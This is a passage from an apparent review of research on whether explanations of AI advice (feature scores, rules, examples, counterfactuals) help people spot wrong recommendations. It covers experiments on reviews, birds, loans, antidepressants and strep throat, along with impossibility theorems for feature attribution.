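That conclusion does not hold for book reviews, where the explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of those reviews were easy to judge without help, so people could see that the system was mistaken and learned to rely on it less. The evidence on wrong advice is limited because the system was wrong about only eight of the 50 reviews and seven of the 20 logic questions. The researchers tested overall accuracy for significance, but not the separate results for right and wrong advice.

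Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. The researchers coded a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked. Among those given explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Some used the highlights to read the review faster.

One remedy was to highlight evidence for both possible answers when the system was unsure. People then agreed less often with its uncertain advice, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. They benefited from doubting the advice only if they also found the right answer themselves.

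### Which minds explanations change

Bansal and colleagues did not ask participants for an answer before giving them advice, so their results cannot show which of the final errors the advice caused. Schemmer and colleagues had participants judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first without advice and then with advice that was right half the time. One group also saw highlighted words with LIME's feature scores. The analysis included 199 people.

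| Measure | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People with explanations corrected more of their mistakes (p = .05) and did not give up significantly more of their right answers (p = .54). The researchers argue that the explanations therefore did more than make people follow the AI more often overall. The two rates alone are weak support for this, because the rise of 9.3 points and the drop of 2.4 points could differ by chance. If the rates vary independently, the test statistics imply a standard error of about 6 points for the difference between the two changes.

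The change in accuracy between first and final answers is better evidence. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points without explanations and rose by 2.5 points with them (p = .02). People who start out slightly better than chance would gain nothing by randomly switching more often to a system that is right half the time, so the highlighted words may have helped people choose when to switch. But the benefit was small. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and both were close to guessing.

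The explanations changed what people did but had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the system. People who trusted the system more followed its advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Asking people about their trust would not have revealed how the explanations changed their behavior.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied why explanations might mislead people. Their 200 participants decided whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with advice. The researchers altered some of the data so that the system was wrong half the time. About half the participants saw feature scores. Nobody learned whether their answers were right.

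On average, participants changed 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones, so the advice made their decisions worse overall. In the researchers' statistical model, explanations made the system seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who held those two beliefs changed more right answers to wrong ones. But with these beliefs held constant, people who found the system more transparent changed fewer right answers to wrong ones.

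The study randomly assigned explanations but not participants' views of the system's transparency, competence and responsibility, so someone generally inclined to defer to computers might both rate the system highly and switch answers often. The correlation between getting explanations and giving up right answers was only .105. This is about 0.3 extra errors over the 12 cars, which could easily be chance (p is about .14). The study therefore describes a plausible way for explanations to mislead people but provides little evidence that these explanations did.

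Spillner and colleagues found much larger differences in an analysis they had not planned. Their 283 participants each judged 15 students, with a system that was right about 11 of them. When it disagreed with their first choice, people switched in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. In Schemmer's terms, relative AI reliance was 48% and relative self-reliance was 66%.

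The researchers showed the same kind of feature scores in three formats. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a written explanation and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlighting in the data table made no significant difference. The paper describes these odds ratios as how many times as likely people were to switch, which overstates the effect. If 40% of people would switch without an explanation, odds 6.5 times as high would mean that 81% switch, about twice as many.

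Written explanations were particularly persuasive for people with no experience of AI. These people switched 77% of the time when the advice was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the explanations hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. People with experience switched 51% of the time when the advice was right and 37% when it was wrong.

The comparison of formats has a serious weakness because the groups took part in different rounds. Those with no explanation or with highlighting were in the first round, where the researchers had fixed the advice in advance. Those with written explanations or bar charts were in the second, which used a real model. Differences between the rounds may therefore account for some of the effect. The estimates are also very imprecise. For written explanations, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2 to 22.

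A more direct test is whether explanations change how often people follow advice by different amounts when the advice is right and when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports this test for explanations in ordinary language and finds no significant difference in their effect (p = .387). People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. Appropriate reliance rose by two to four percentage points, but the paper warns against taking this as evidence that people got better at recognising right advice.

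All these experiments are about single pieces of advice. Explanations can also mislead people who are deciding whether a system should be used at all. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that explanations could make a biased model look acceptable. Counting how often people follow wrong advice might not reveal that problem, because a model can be right about most cases and still treat one group unfairly.

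### When persuasion helps

If a system is more accurate than its users, persuading them to follow it more often can improve their decisions even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong. With two possible answers, exactly one side is right whenever the person and the system disagree. Let D be the number of disagreements and q the share of them in which the system is right. The system then gets

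Dq − D(1 − q) = D(2q − 1)

more answers right than the person does alone. Suppose an explanation makes people who would otherwise keep their own answers switch in a share s of the disagreements, whether or not the advice is right. On average, they gain sD(2q − 1) correct decisions. This is positive whenever the system is more accurate than the person, and it can never exceed the system's lead.

An AI system can be much more accurate than the people it advises. Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's performance. In one of them, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87% of the time. They would have done better to follow its advice more often. The same was true in all eight studies, because people working with the system never did better than the system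 alone.

The argument is strongest when users cannot recognise the system's mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors follow no detectable pattern, people should always follow a system that is more accurate than they are. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes persuading users more selectively, by giving supporting explanations only when their trust is low. Its hypothesis is that users will then reject right advice less often, without an equal increase in how often they accept wrong advice.

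Following more recommendations does not help people who already choose well when to switch. In the invented example, the person without explanations got 21 answers right, but would have got only 20 right by following every recommendation. If following every recommendation is best, the person adds nothing to accuracy, and the system might as well decide alone.

Often the computer may not decide alone, because the law or medical ethics requires a person to take responsibility. Bansal and colleagues worry that explanations would then simply reassure doctors into agreeing with the computer. A doctor persuaded in this way is a poor safeguard for the kinds of patients the system handles badly.

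People can also have good reason to follow a system without an explanation of the particular case. Someone who knows that the system is right on about 87% of similar reviews, and that people alone are right on about 51%, has strong grounds for taking its advice. In the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, showing the system's confidence worked about as well as adding an explanation. Such figures are useful only if they are accurate for the cases at hand, so somebody has to check them.

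## Rules and examples when the advice is wrong

An explanation can help someone catch wrong advice if it contains evidence against that advice. A rule might use a factor that shouldn't matter, or a threshold that the reader knows is too high. An example might show a similar case that turned out differently from what the system predicts. But researchers have seldom compared rules with examples directly. Most experiments on this question compare examples with feature scores, and two of them reached opposite conclusions about examples.

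### Examples with the true answer attached

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they made decisions with an AI's help. Half judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The others read online biographies and decided whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The participants were highly educated, and 73% had often used machine learning tools or considered themselves experts.

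Participants practised on five cases with feedback, then decided 16 cases alone, and then decided the same 16 with the system's advice, which was right for ten and wrong for six. They saw LIME's feature scores with eight of the cases and two examples with each of the other eight. The examples were the training cases most similar to the one being decided. Each example came with the system's prediction and the true answer, so participants could tell when the system had been wrong.

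The average share of correct decisions was:

| Task | Person alone | With feature scores | With examples | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

People did better with examples than they or the system did alone. The improvement over working alone was significant for biographies (p = .04) and marginal for income (p = .07). Feature scores did not significantly change overall accuracy in either task.

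In the published counts, participants did better with examples than with feature scores only when the advice was wrong. Across the two tasks, they got 34 of 78 decisions right with examples (44%) and 16 of 78 with feature scores (21%) when the advice was wrong. When the advice was right, they got 114 of 130 decisions right (88%) with each kind of explanation.

The study has no group that got advice without an explanation, so it can't show that examples are better than plain advice. Everyone also worked alone first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing a case for the second time. That would not explain the difference between examples and feature scores, because participants saw all the cases twice. But Chen and colleagues ask readers to treat the numbers as exploratory, because each task had only 13 participants.

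### Three routes past the system

Chen and colleagues used the recordings to work out how people came to overrule the system. They describe three routes, all starting from intuition, their term for the beliefs and rules of thumb people bring to a decision.

Some people had a firm view of the outcome. One participant, for example, ignored the system's prediction for a truck driver because they believed that truck drivers who haul private goods earn a lot. People without a firm view searched the explanation for reasons to doubt the advice, and tended to accept it if they found none. Feature scores seemed to interfere with people's own views, especially in the biographies, where the highlighting lay on top of the text. One participant complained that the highlights made them "think less". In ten biography cases, people with feature scores abandoned a correct answer to follow wrong advice. They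 admitted that their own view was weak in three cases, agreed with the explanation in three others, and disagreed with it in the remaining four.

Others relied on what they knew about the features. When shown feature scores, they disagreed with the weight the system gave to a fact such as age. Few people know precisely how much age should count, so they either couldn't judge the scores or objected to something trivial. Some therefore rejected correct advice that matched their own earlier answer. People shown examples compared the cases instead, and sometimes noticed a feature they had overlooked. In one case, the system classed a person as a teacher, but a participant noticed that the biography mentioned the same kind of sophisticated art venues as the two examples, both of professors.

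The last route was to notice the system's limits. Feature scores can reveal that a decision was close, if the scores for and against it nearly cancel out, but participants noticed this only twice when the advice was wrong and their own first answer had been right. Mistakes in the examples were much easier to see. Adding up the published counts for both tasks gives the following results for wrong advice:

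| What the two examples showed | Decisions with wrong advice | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|
| System right about both | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| System right about one | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| System wrong about both | 23 | 20 (87%) |

When the system had been right about at least one example, people made the correct decision in only 14 of 55 cases (25%), little better than the 21% with feature scores. Nearly all of the advantage of examples therefore came from cases in which the system had been wrong about both. Being wrong about both was also a reliable sign of bad advice in this sample, as it never happened when the system's advice was right.

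These are still correlations, because the researchers did not randomly assign which cases had two misjudged neighbours. In the income task, two such neighbours would usually also suggest the right answer. If the system had wrongly placed two similar people below $50,000, the person being judged probably earned more too.

The warning also works only if the model makes mistakes on the cases it learned from. Some models fit their training data almost perfectly, so examples from those data would nearly always make the system look right, however often it failed on new cases. Designers could avoid this by taking examples from cases the model had not seen in training.

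### More examples, more wrong birds

Casolin and colleagues asked 274 people, most of them psychology students or online workers, to name the species of bird in 12 photographs. Participants had a reference picture of every species. For each photograph they gave an answer, saw the system's suggestion and could then change their answer. The suggestion was right for seven photographs and wrong for five.

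One group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw which parts of the photograph had contributed most to it, which is how feature scores usually appear for images. A third group saw the two most similar photographs from the training data, and a fourth saw two such photographs with the important parts highlighted. Participants were not shown the true species or the system's prediction for the example photographs.

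In the table, relative AI reliance again measures how often people corrected their mistakes after correct advice, and relative self-reliance measures how often they kept a correct answer despite wrong advice.

| Group | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Feature scores | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
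| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Examples with highlighting | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Advice made every group more accurate, but adding an explanation did not improve accuracy further. Taken together, the two groups that saw examples gave up more of their right answers for wrong advice than the group that saw only advice. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.0 to 24.6 percentage points, so the effect could be large or negligible. The same two groups also corrected more of their mistakes than the group that saw feature scores. Examples apparently made people more willing to change their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong.

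In a second part of the experiment, participants had to guess the system's suggestion for four new photographs from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong and both examples belonged to the suggested species, people who saw examples guessed it about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw feature scores, since two photographs of the suggested species nearly give the answer away. The result also indicates why examples might have made wrong suggestions more convincing. If the system mistakes one bird for another, and two photographs of the wrong species look much like the bird being identified, they seem to confirm the mistake. Similar cases made errors look more reasonable in *Play MNIST For Me!* in much the same way.

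### Why the results differ

The most convincing explanation for the conflict is that only Chen's participants could see the system's past mistakes. Casolin's team left out the labels so that examples and feature scores would contain the same amount of information. This made the comparison fairer but removed what had helped Chen's participants most. Chen's counts support this explanation, since examples were hardly better than feature scores unless both exposed a mistake.

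An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) fits the same pattern. It tested explanations of predictions about, among other things, whether offenders would be arrested again. According to Casolin and colleagues, feature scores helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but examples did not. Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin used only examples the system had got right. They always showed one example with the same prediction as the case being judged and one with a different prediction. The second example may not have been very similar to the case, so people would have had trouble using it to judge the advice.

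Other studies suggest that examples can help even without exposing the system's past mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which people accepted wrong advice less often with prototypes than with feature scores. The participants also had to rate how similar each prototype was to the case in front of them, which made a poor match hard to overlook. Casolin and colleagues cite an image task by Humer and others in which examples helped people identify wrong advice, while feature scores had no significant effect.

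Thinking aloud may also have affected the results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't have to talk may pay less attention to explanations, particularly when little is at stake. But Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, cite Ericsson and Simon, who argued that thinking aloud does no more than slow people down slightly if researchers give the right instructions. Anjara's team used the method to learn what ten oncologists thought of example-based explanations for predictions of lung cancer relapse. Ericsson and Simon's argument may not fully apply to Chen's experiment, because the moderator prompted quiet participants to share their thoughts, which could have made them reason more than they otherwise would.

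Chen's participants thought aloud with both kinds of explanation, so thinking aloud can explain why examples did better only if it helped people more with examples than with feature scores. That is plausible, because comparing cases takes effort that people might otherwise avoid. But in the small think-aloud study by Buçinca and colleagues, people tended to accept wrong advice more often with examples. Those examples did not show the system's errors on other plates.

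The tasks differed too. An example can teach readers of biographies new facts, such as what a particular organisation does. Participants in the bird experiment already had a reference picture of every species, so two more photographs probably taught them little. People also see at a glance that two birds look alike, but have to compare two income profiles line by line. A quick impression of similarity may be more persuasive and less informative than a careful comparison.

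Differences in ability are a less likely reason. People in both studies were right about 60% of the time without help, and the systems were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 58.3%. Within the bird experiment, however, reliance differed between explanation styles only among people whose first answers were at least as accurate as the system's. In this group, only people who got advice without an explanation became more accurate, and the evidence for that was weak. People who were less accurate than the system improved with every kind of support, as one would expect.

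Chen and colleagues expect examples to help people who know little about a subject most, because these people can notice the system's mistakes without a firm view of their own. They report that the five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. This is weak support, because people chosen for a low score tend to do better the next time anyway. These five participants would also have scored 62.5% by following all of the advice.

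Researchers could test whether the true answers make the difference by giving two groups the same examples but showing the answers to only one group. Including a group with plain advice and letting everyone work silently would also address most of the other explanations.

### When the explanation doesn't fit

Morrison and others (2024) varied the correctness of explanations in another bird experiment, which used plain-language descriptions of features and example photographs. According to Casolin and colleagues, examples that disagreed with the system's suggestion were particularly deceptive. Participants may have used them to decide how far to trust the system rather than to check the suggestion. Someone who does this might reject a correct suggestion just because the software picked a bad example.

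Examples that agreed with a wrong suggestion could also mislead people, especially those who knew a lot about birds. Perhaps these experts recognised the species in the examples and so found the match more convincing. Experts also start with more right answers that they could change to wrong ones, but that wouldn't affect a measure that counts only cases in which their first answer was right.

Casolin's own experiment suggests that the quality of the match matters more for examples than for feature scores. When a suggestion was right but only one of the two examples belonged to the suggested species, people who saw examples were 29 percentage points worse at guessing the suggestion than people who saw feature scores. A designer who uses examples therefore depends heavily on the software that selects them, because poor matches may lead people to doubt right advice. Good matches make the advice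 clearer and more convincing, including when it is wrong.

### Rules against examples

None of the experiments described so far in this comparison used if-then rules. The insulin study did, and its examples seemed more persuasive than its rules, although the difference was not significant. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared rules with several other kinds of explanation. Its 288 online participants decided whether to approve loan applications, each described by 11 facts such as income and credit history. They practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without it and earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

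One group worked without the system, and another saw its advice, its confidence in that advice and its general accuracy of 83%. The other four groups also saw an explanation:

- a rule made with the anchors method, along with its precision and coverage
- the three most similar applications, with the system's prediction for each
- feature scores
- three counterfactuals

Cau and Spano had expected feature scores to lead to the most accurate decisions, but they found no significant differences in accuracy between the groups. The examples did not include the true outcomes of the similar applications, so participants couldn't use them to spot the system's mistakes, as participants in Chen's study had. Twelve participants found the rules useful and easy to understand, while another twelve found them hard to understand, and some of these wanted a reason for the rule.

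The system's confidence influenced people more than the style of explanation did. The table shows how often participants followed each of the eight pieces of advice, with all the groups that received advice combined:

| Advice | System's confidence | Share of people who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 90%, 85% |
| Right | Low | 71%, 56%, 44% |
| Wrong | High | 85%, 73% |
| Wrong | Low | 72% |

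On average, people followed 69% of the right advice and 77% of the wrong advice. They made the correct decision only 52% of the time, but would have reached 62.5% by following all the advice. Part of the reason is that the system was confident about two of its three mistakes but only two of its five right answers. The loans it misjudged may also have misled people, since participants followed the low-confidence wrong advice more often than any of the low-confidence right advice. With only eight applications, the result could depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

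An unplanned analysis suggests that counterfactuals may help people reject wrong advice. In the model for accuracy, the coefficient for counterfactuals was 0.87 (p = .0015), and their interaction with right advice was −0.84 (p = .013). If the model's baseline is wrong advice, as the description suggests, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 (e^0.87) when the advice was wrong and hardly changed them (e^(0.87 − 0.84) ≈ 1.03) when it was right.

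Cau and Spano interpret the same numbers differently. They think counterfactuals improve decisions overall but can confuse people when the advice is right. Either way, the result comes from one of many additional comparisons, so it needs a separate test. Participants also rated counterfactuals harder to understand than feature scores (p = .015).

An earlier experiment by Cau and others (2023) gives the clearest result on rules, examples and wrong advice. The researchers grouped explanations by the kind of reasoning they invite. Rules are deductive because they apply a general condition to the case, and examples are inductive because the reader generalises from them. They classed feature scores as abductive, which means reasoning from an outcome to what best accounts for it.

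In a study by Cau and Spano, participants made stock-trading decisions, a task where even a good system is often uncertain. Cau and Spano report that when the system was confident but wrong, people tended to follow it more with examples than with rules or feature scores. This agrees with the direction of the insulin result, but the two studies differ in subject and design. Neither shows that rules are safe, because people may have found rules less persuasive, in which case they would also lose some of the benefit of correct advice.

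### Doctors and nurses

Most participants in these experiments had no professional knowledge of the subject. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, however, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) had 220 American clinicians, mainly psychiatrists, choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases, five without advice and 12 with it. The advice was simulated, and a third of it was wrong. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient, giving 1 for the best choices, 0.5 for fair ones and 0 for the worst.

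The study included two explanations with real content and one placebo. The first listed four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation, but did not fully explain how. The second gave prescribing rules written by two experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients who have trouble sleeping. The placebo consisted only of a statement that the system used the patient's diagnostic codes.

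Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice. With advice, their average scores were:

| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered scores overall. Of the individual explanations, only the list of facts led to scores significantly below those without advice (p = .004). The listed facts were true of the patient, which may have made a bad recommendation seem tailored to that person. Clinicians would have had to notice for themselves that another fact, such as heart disease, was a reason not to prescribe the drug.

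The prescribing rules had the highest average when the advice was wrong, but the differences between the explanations were not significant, so this is only weak evidence that rules protect clinicians from wrong advice. The result also may not apply to rules that describe when a system gives its advice, like those in the insulin and loan experiments. The prescribing rules stated medical knowledge, which a psychiatrist could use to check a recommendation directly.

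Clinicians seem to have ignored much of the advice. The system alone would have scored 0.667, but clinicians scored 0.356 with its help, almost exactly what they scored without it. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all, yet the more familiar group rated the advice as more helpful. An explanation can't mislead people very often if they rarely follow the advice, so the effects might be larger among clinicians who depend on a system more.

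*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared examples with feature scores among 121 clinicians who treat patients remotely. For each case, the clinicians read a short description, looked at a photograph of the patient's throat and decided whether the patient had strep throat. They had the Centor score, a standard checklist of symptoms, for the first four cases and advice from a simulated AI system for the next four.

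Along with the advice, one group saw figures on the system's accuracy, another saw feature scores for signs such as pus and redness, and a third saw four other throats, two with the same diagnosis as the advice and two with the opposite one. Clinicians agreed with the advice 76% of the time with examples and 63% of the time with feature scores (p = .004). Examples helped mainly with patients who did not have strep throat. Clinicians who saw examples correctly identified 90% of these patients, compared with 65% for those who saw feature scores (p = .001). Both groups recognised about 60% of the infected patients.

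The advice in this experiment was always right, so clinicians who agreed with it were always right. Examples that merely persuaded them would have produced the same improvement as examples that helped them read a photograph. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice would have different consequences. Other clinical evidence is no clearer. Casolin and colleagues cite an experiment by Du and others (2022) that found no significant difference in how often people accepted a recommendation when it came with examples rather than feature scores.

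The comparison with the Centor score, a checklist, doesn't reveal much about explanations either. Clinicians using the checklist recognised only 10% of infected patients, but it gave even these patients a probability of infection of just 11 to 17%, while the AI system stated "positive" or "negative". Also, nobody saw the AI's advice without supporting information.

Clinicians could also refer patients for a laboratory test. They referred 40% of the patients without strep throat when they saw examples and 51% when they saw feature scores, though this difference could be due to chance. In practice, the test might catch a wrong diagnosis that a clinician had accepted, but the patient would have to travel to a clinic, which remote treatment is supposed to avoid.

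## What an explanation of one decision leaves out

Suppose the insulin adviser recommends a lower dose because the patient plans more than 20 minutes of exercise. The rule is true of the system, and the patient can check that it applies tonight. It still leaves three questions open:

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| How does the system decide in general? | All its factors and thresholds, and what it does when they conflict |
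| Why does the rule hold? | Exercise lowers blood glucose, so the body needs less insulin |
| Is the advice right? | Evidence that a lower dose suits this patient tonight |

A whole-system explanation would answer the question about how the system decides. The fact about exercise is one of the underlying reasons, which explain what causes a rule to hold, beyond the fact that the system uses it.

People can know what a system will advise, the medical reasons for the advice, or whether it was right, without knowing the other two. A patient who has memorised every threshold can predict the advice without knowing why exercise matters. A doctor knows why it matters but can't guess whether the system's threshold is 20 or 30 minutes. A patient who measures their blood glucose after dinner may find out that the dose was wrong without learning anything about the system or the medical reasons.

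Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that an "explanation" in this field generally describes how a model works rather than how the world works. Researchers who expect such explanations to improve decisions therefore hope that information about the model will help people judge what is right for a patient.

### Two correct rules and a third dinner

Suppose a system can recommend a lower, normal or higher dose. On Monday it is 18 °C and the patient plans 40 minutes of exercise. The system advises a lower dose, with the explanation that it would have advised a normal dose for 20 minutes of exercise or less. On Tuesday it is 29 °C and the patient plans no exercise. The system advises a higher dose, with the explanation that it would have advised a normal dose at 26 °C or below. Both explanations are correct. On Wednesday it is 29 °C and the patient plans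 40 minutes of exercise, and the patient can't work out from the two explanations which dose the system will advise.

| How the system might work | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise takes priority over temperature | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Temperature takes priority over exercise | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| The two cancel out | Lower | Higher | Normal |

All three systems fit everything the patient has read, but each gives different advice on Wednesday. A longer rule for Monday could have included the condition that the temperature was no higher than 26 °C. But a method that searches for short rules is unlikely to add this condition if hot evenings are rare. If 4% of the variants it samples have temperatures above 26 °C, the short rule can be wrong about all of them and still have a precision of 96%.

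Examples leave even more open. Suppose an adviser with only two possible recommendations shows the patient two past dinners. A lower dose was right with 35 minutes of exercise at 22 °C, and a higher dose was right with 10 minutes at 28 °C. At least three decision boundaries fit both examples:

| Possible boundary | 35 min, 22 °C (shown) | 10 min, 28 °C (shown) | 35 min, 26 °C (new) | 10 min, 21 °C (new) |
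|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower dose above 20 minutes | Lower | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Lower dose below 25 °C | Lower | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Lower dose if the minutes exceed 5 × (temperature − 20) | Lower | Higher | Lower | Lower |

A better pair would differ only in exercise, say 35 and 10 minutes, both at 22 °C. That would rule out the boundary based on temperature alone, but the other two boundaries would still fit.

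The system in the 2021 insulin experiments could have had the same problem. Some of its factors lowered the dose and others raised it. The published table of rules gives no order of priority, and the paper doesn't report whether any situation included both kinds of factor.

### The argument from missing reasons

Van der Waa and colleagues think that this kind of gap explains their disappointing results. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

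1. The rules and examples gave details of single decisions and left out the underlying reasons.
2. To predict advice in new cases, or to notice when it is wrong, people need a more general or causal account.
3. This is the main reason why neither kind of explanation improved predictions or decisions.

The first premise is true of the examples but only partly true of the rules. For example, a threshold of 17 minutes applies to every dinner at which exercise is decisive. Only six factors mattered in the experiment, so a participant who had read one rule about each would have known the whole system, apart from any priorities. If the six factors were decisive equally often, each decided three of the 18 learning situations.

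The second premise conflates two needs. The researchers call for explanations based on an "overall causal model describing the behavior of the system", which would show how the system works. Several participants wanted to know why a certain rule held, and answering that might require a fact about the body instead. One person in the group without explanations just wanted to know the system's rules.

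People can predict a system's decisions without knowing the underlying reasons. Anyone with a list of all the thresholds could do it, and in the SafeLimit experiment on drink-driving, explanations of single decisions were enough to improve people's later predictions.

Knowing the underlying reasons may not be enough to catch errors either. In the second insulin experiment, knowing that exercise lowers blood glucose might have helped people remember the rules, and they would have known which way to change the dose. But they still could not have identified the wrong advice, because they would not have known whether 18 minutes of exercise was enough to require a change.

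The conclusion is a conjecture, because no group received underlying reasons or the complete rules. The evidence for it comes from participants' comments afterwards. Several said the explanations were hard to apply to new situations and lacked a causal rationale. These comments are a good reason to test fuller explanations, but people can be wrong about what would help them.

The easy task and the short learning block could also account for the results. The researchers believe a longer block would have produced stronger effects. If more practice with the same rules would have improved people's predictions, the missing reasons can't be the only cause.

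A direct test would need four groups, given either single rules or the complete rules, with or without reasons. It should include dinners at which two factors conflict, and some advice that a person could recognise as wrong from the reasons. Van der Waa and colleagues planned to study interactive explanations that combine rules and examples, as well as methods that trace the causes of the system's behaviour.

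### Knowledge the reader has to supply

Even a perfect account of the system may not reveal its mistakes. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a formal argument for this. They distinguish three things a person might understand about a case X:

- the right answer, f(X)
- the system's answer, g(X)
- whether the system is wrong, which is the case when f(X) ≠ g(X)

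Most methods compute an explanation from g alone. The first theorem is that such an explanation can help people work out the system's answer when they haven't seen it. The second is that, once people have seen the answer, the explanation can't improve their understanding of the right answer or of the system's error unless they already know something about the task. Without that knowledge, the best they can do is follow the system's advice.

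The proof of the second theorem relies on the fact that, for a given case and system, an explanation computed from the system adds no information about the right answer. The proof assumes that the system's output is the best answer it can give. If the explanation contained evidence that could correct the output, the system could have used that evidence itself.

Chen, Feng and colleagues imagine an alien who doesn't understand human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the system highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the system associates this string of characters with sports. But the alien doesn't know what sports are, so it can't tell whether the system has put a text under the right topic.

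People with some knowledge of the task can use an explanation to judge whether the system used relevant information and whether that information affected the answer in the right way. For example, a patient who read that the adviser had raised the dose because of planned exercise could spot the mistake if they knew that exercise lowers blood glucose.

This knowledge can also mislead readers. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign that a review was fake. The fake reviews were all about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. Readers might think a city's name is irrelevant and reject the prediction, and so miss what the explanation could have taught them about fake reviews.

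The theorems don't imply that explanations are useless, because hardly anyone is as ignorant as the alien. They also concern a person's understanding of single cases, not what someone might learn over many. And they cover only explanations computed from the system alone. Examples that come with the true answer add information from outside the system, which may be why examples helped people most when they exposed the system's past mistakes. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest adding such information to explanations, such as how accurate the system is when "Chicago" is an important word.

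In the researchers' own experiments, people agreed with the system more often when the cues that would let them use their knowledge of the task were removed. They also agreed more often when the explanation matched what they already believed. These results support the general idea but, according to the researchers, don't directly confirm the theorems.

Some advice is easy to check without knowing anything about the system that gave it. Anyone who knows what counts as a valid path through a maze can trace a suggested route and see whether it reaches the exit. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) uses maze solving to argue that people can verify a recommendation only if they know enough about the task to recognise a solution. An insulin dose is harder to check, because even an expert can't tell the right dose just from the description of a meal.

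### What feature scores cannot settle

Some explanations don't even settle what the system would do in a slightly different case. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for a family of feature scores that includes SHAP and a method for neural networks called Integrated Gradients. These methods compare the present case with a baseline, such as the average of the training data. They have two properties:

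- Completeness: the scores for all features add up to the difference between the system's output for this case and its average output for the baseline.
- Linearity: if the system just adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution.

In an invented example, two systems recommend an insulin dose based only on the temperature. It is 20 °C tonight, and the baseline is one evening at 10 °C and one at 30 °C.

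| Temperature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C (baseline) | 6 units | 10 units |
| 19 °C | 9 units | 11 units |
| 20 °C (tonight) | 10 units | 10 units |
| 21 °C | 11 units | 9 units |
| 30 °C (baseline) | 10 units | 6 units |

Both systems recommend 10 units of insulin tonight and an average of 8 for the baseline. Temperature is the only feature, so completeness requires its score to be 10 − 8 = +2 in both systems. But if the evening were one degree warmer, system A would recommend more insulin and system B would recommend less. A patient who took the positive score to mean that warmer weather calls for more insulin would be wrong about system B.

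The general theorem applies to models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the present case with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. The baseline must also include values outside the range the user is asking about. Suppose a user wants to know from a feature's score whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the output. Let a be the user's probability of answering correctly for the least favourable model whose output rises, and b the same probability for the least favourable model whose output falls. Then

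a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0, so the score cannot guarantee a better result than guessing. The reason, as in the example, is that any behaviour near tonight's temperature can occur with any score. The model's behaviour on distant baseline evenings can make up the difference.

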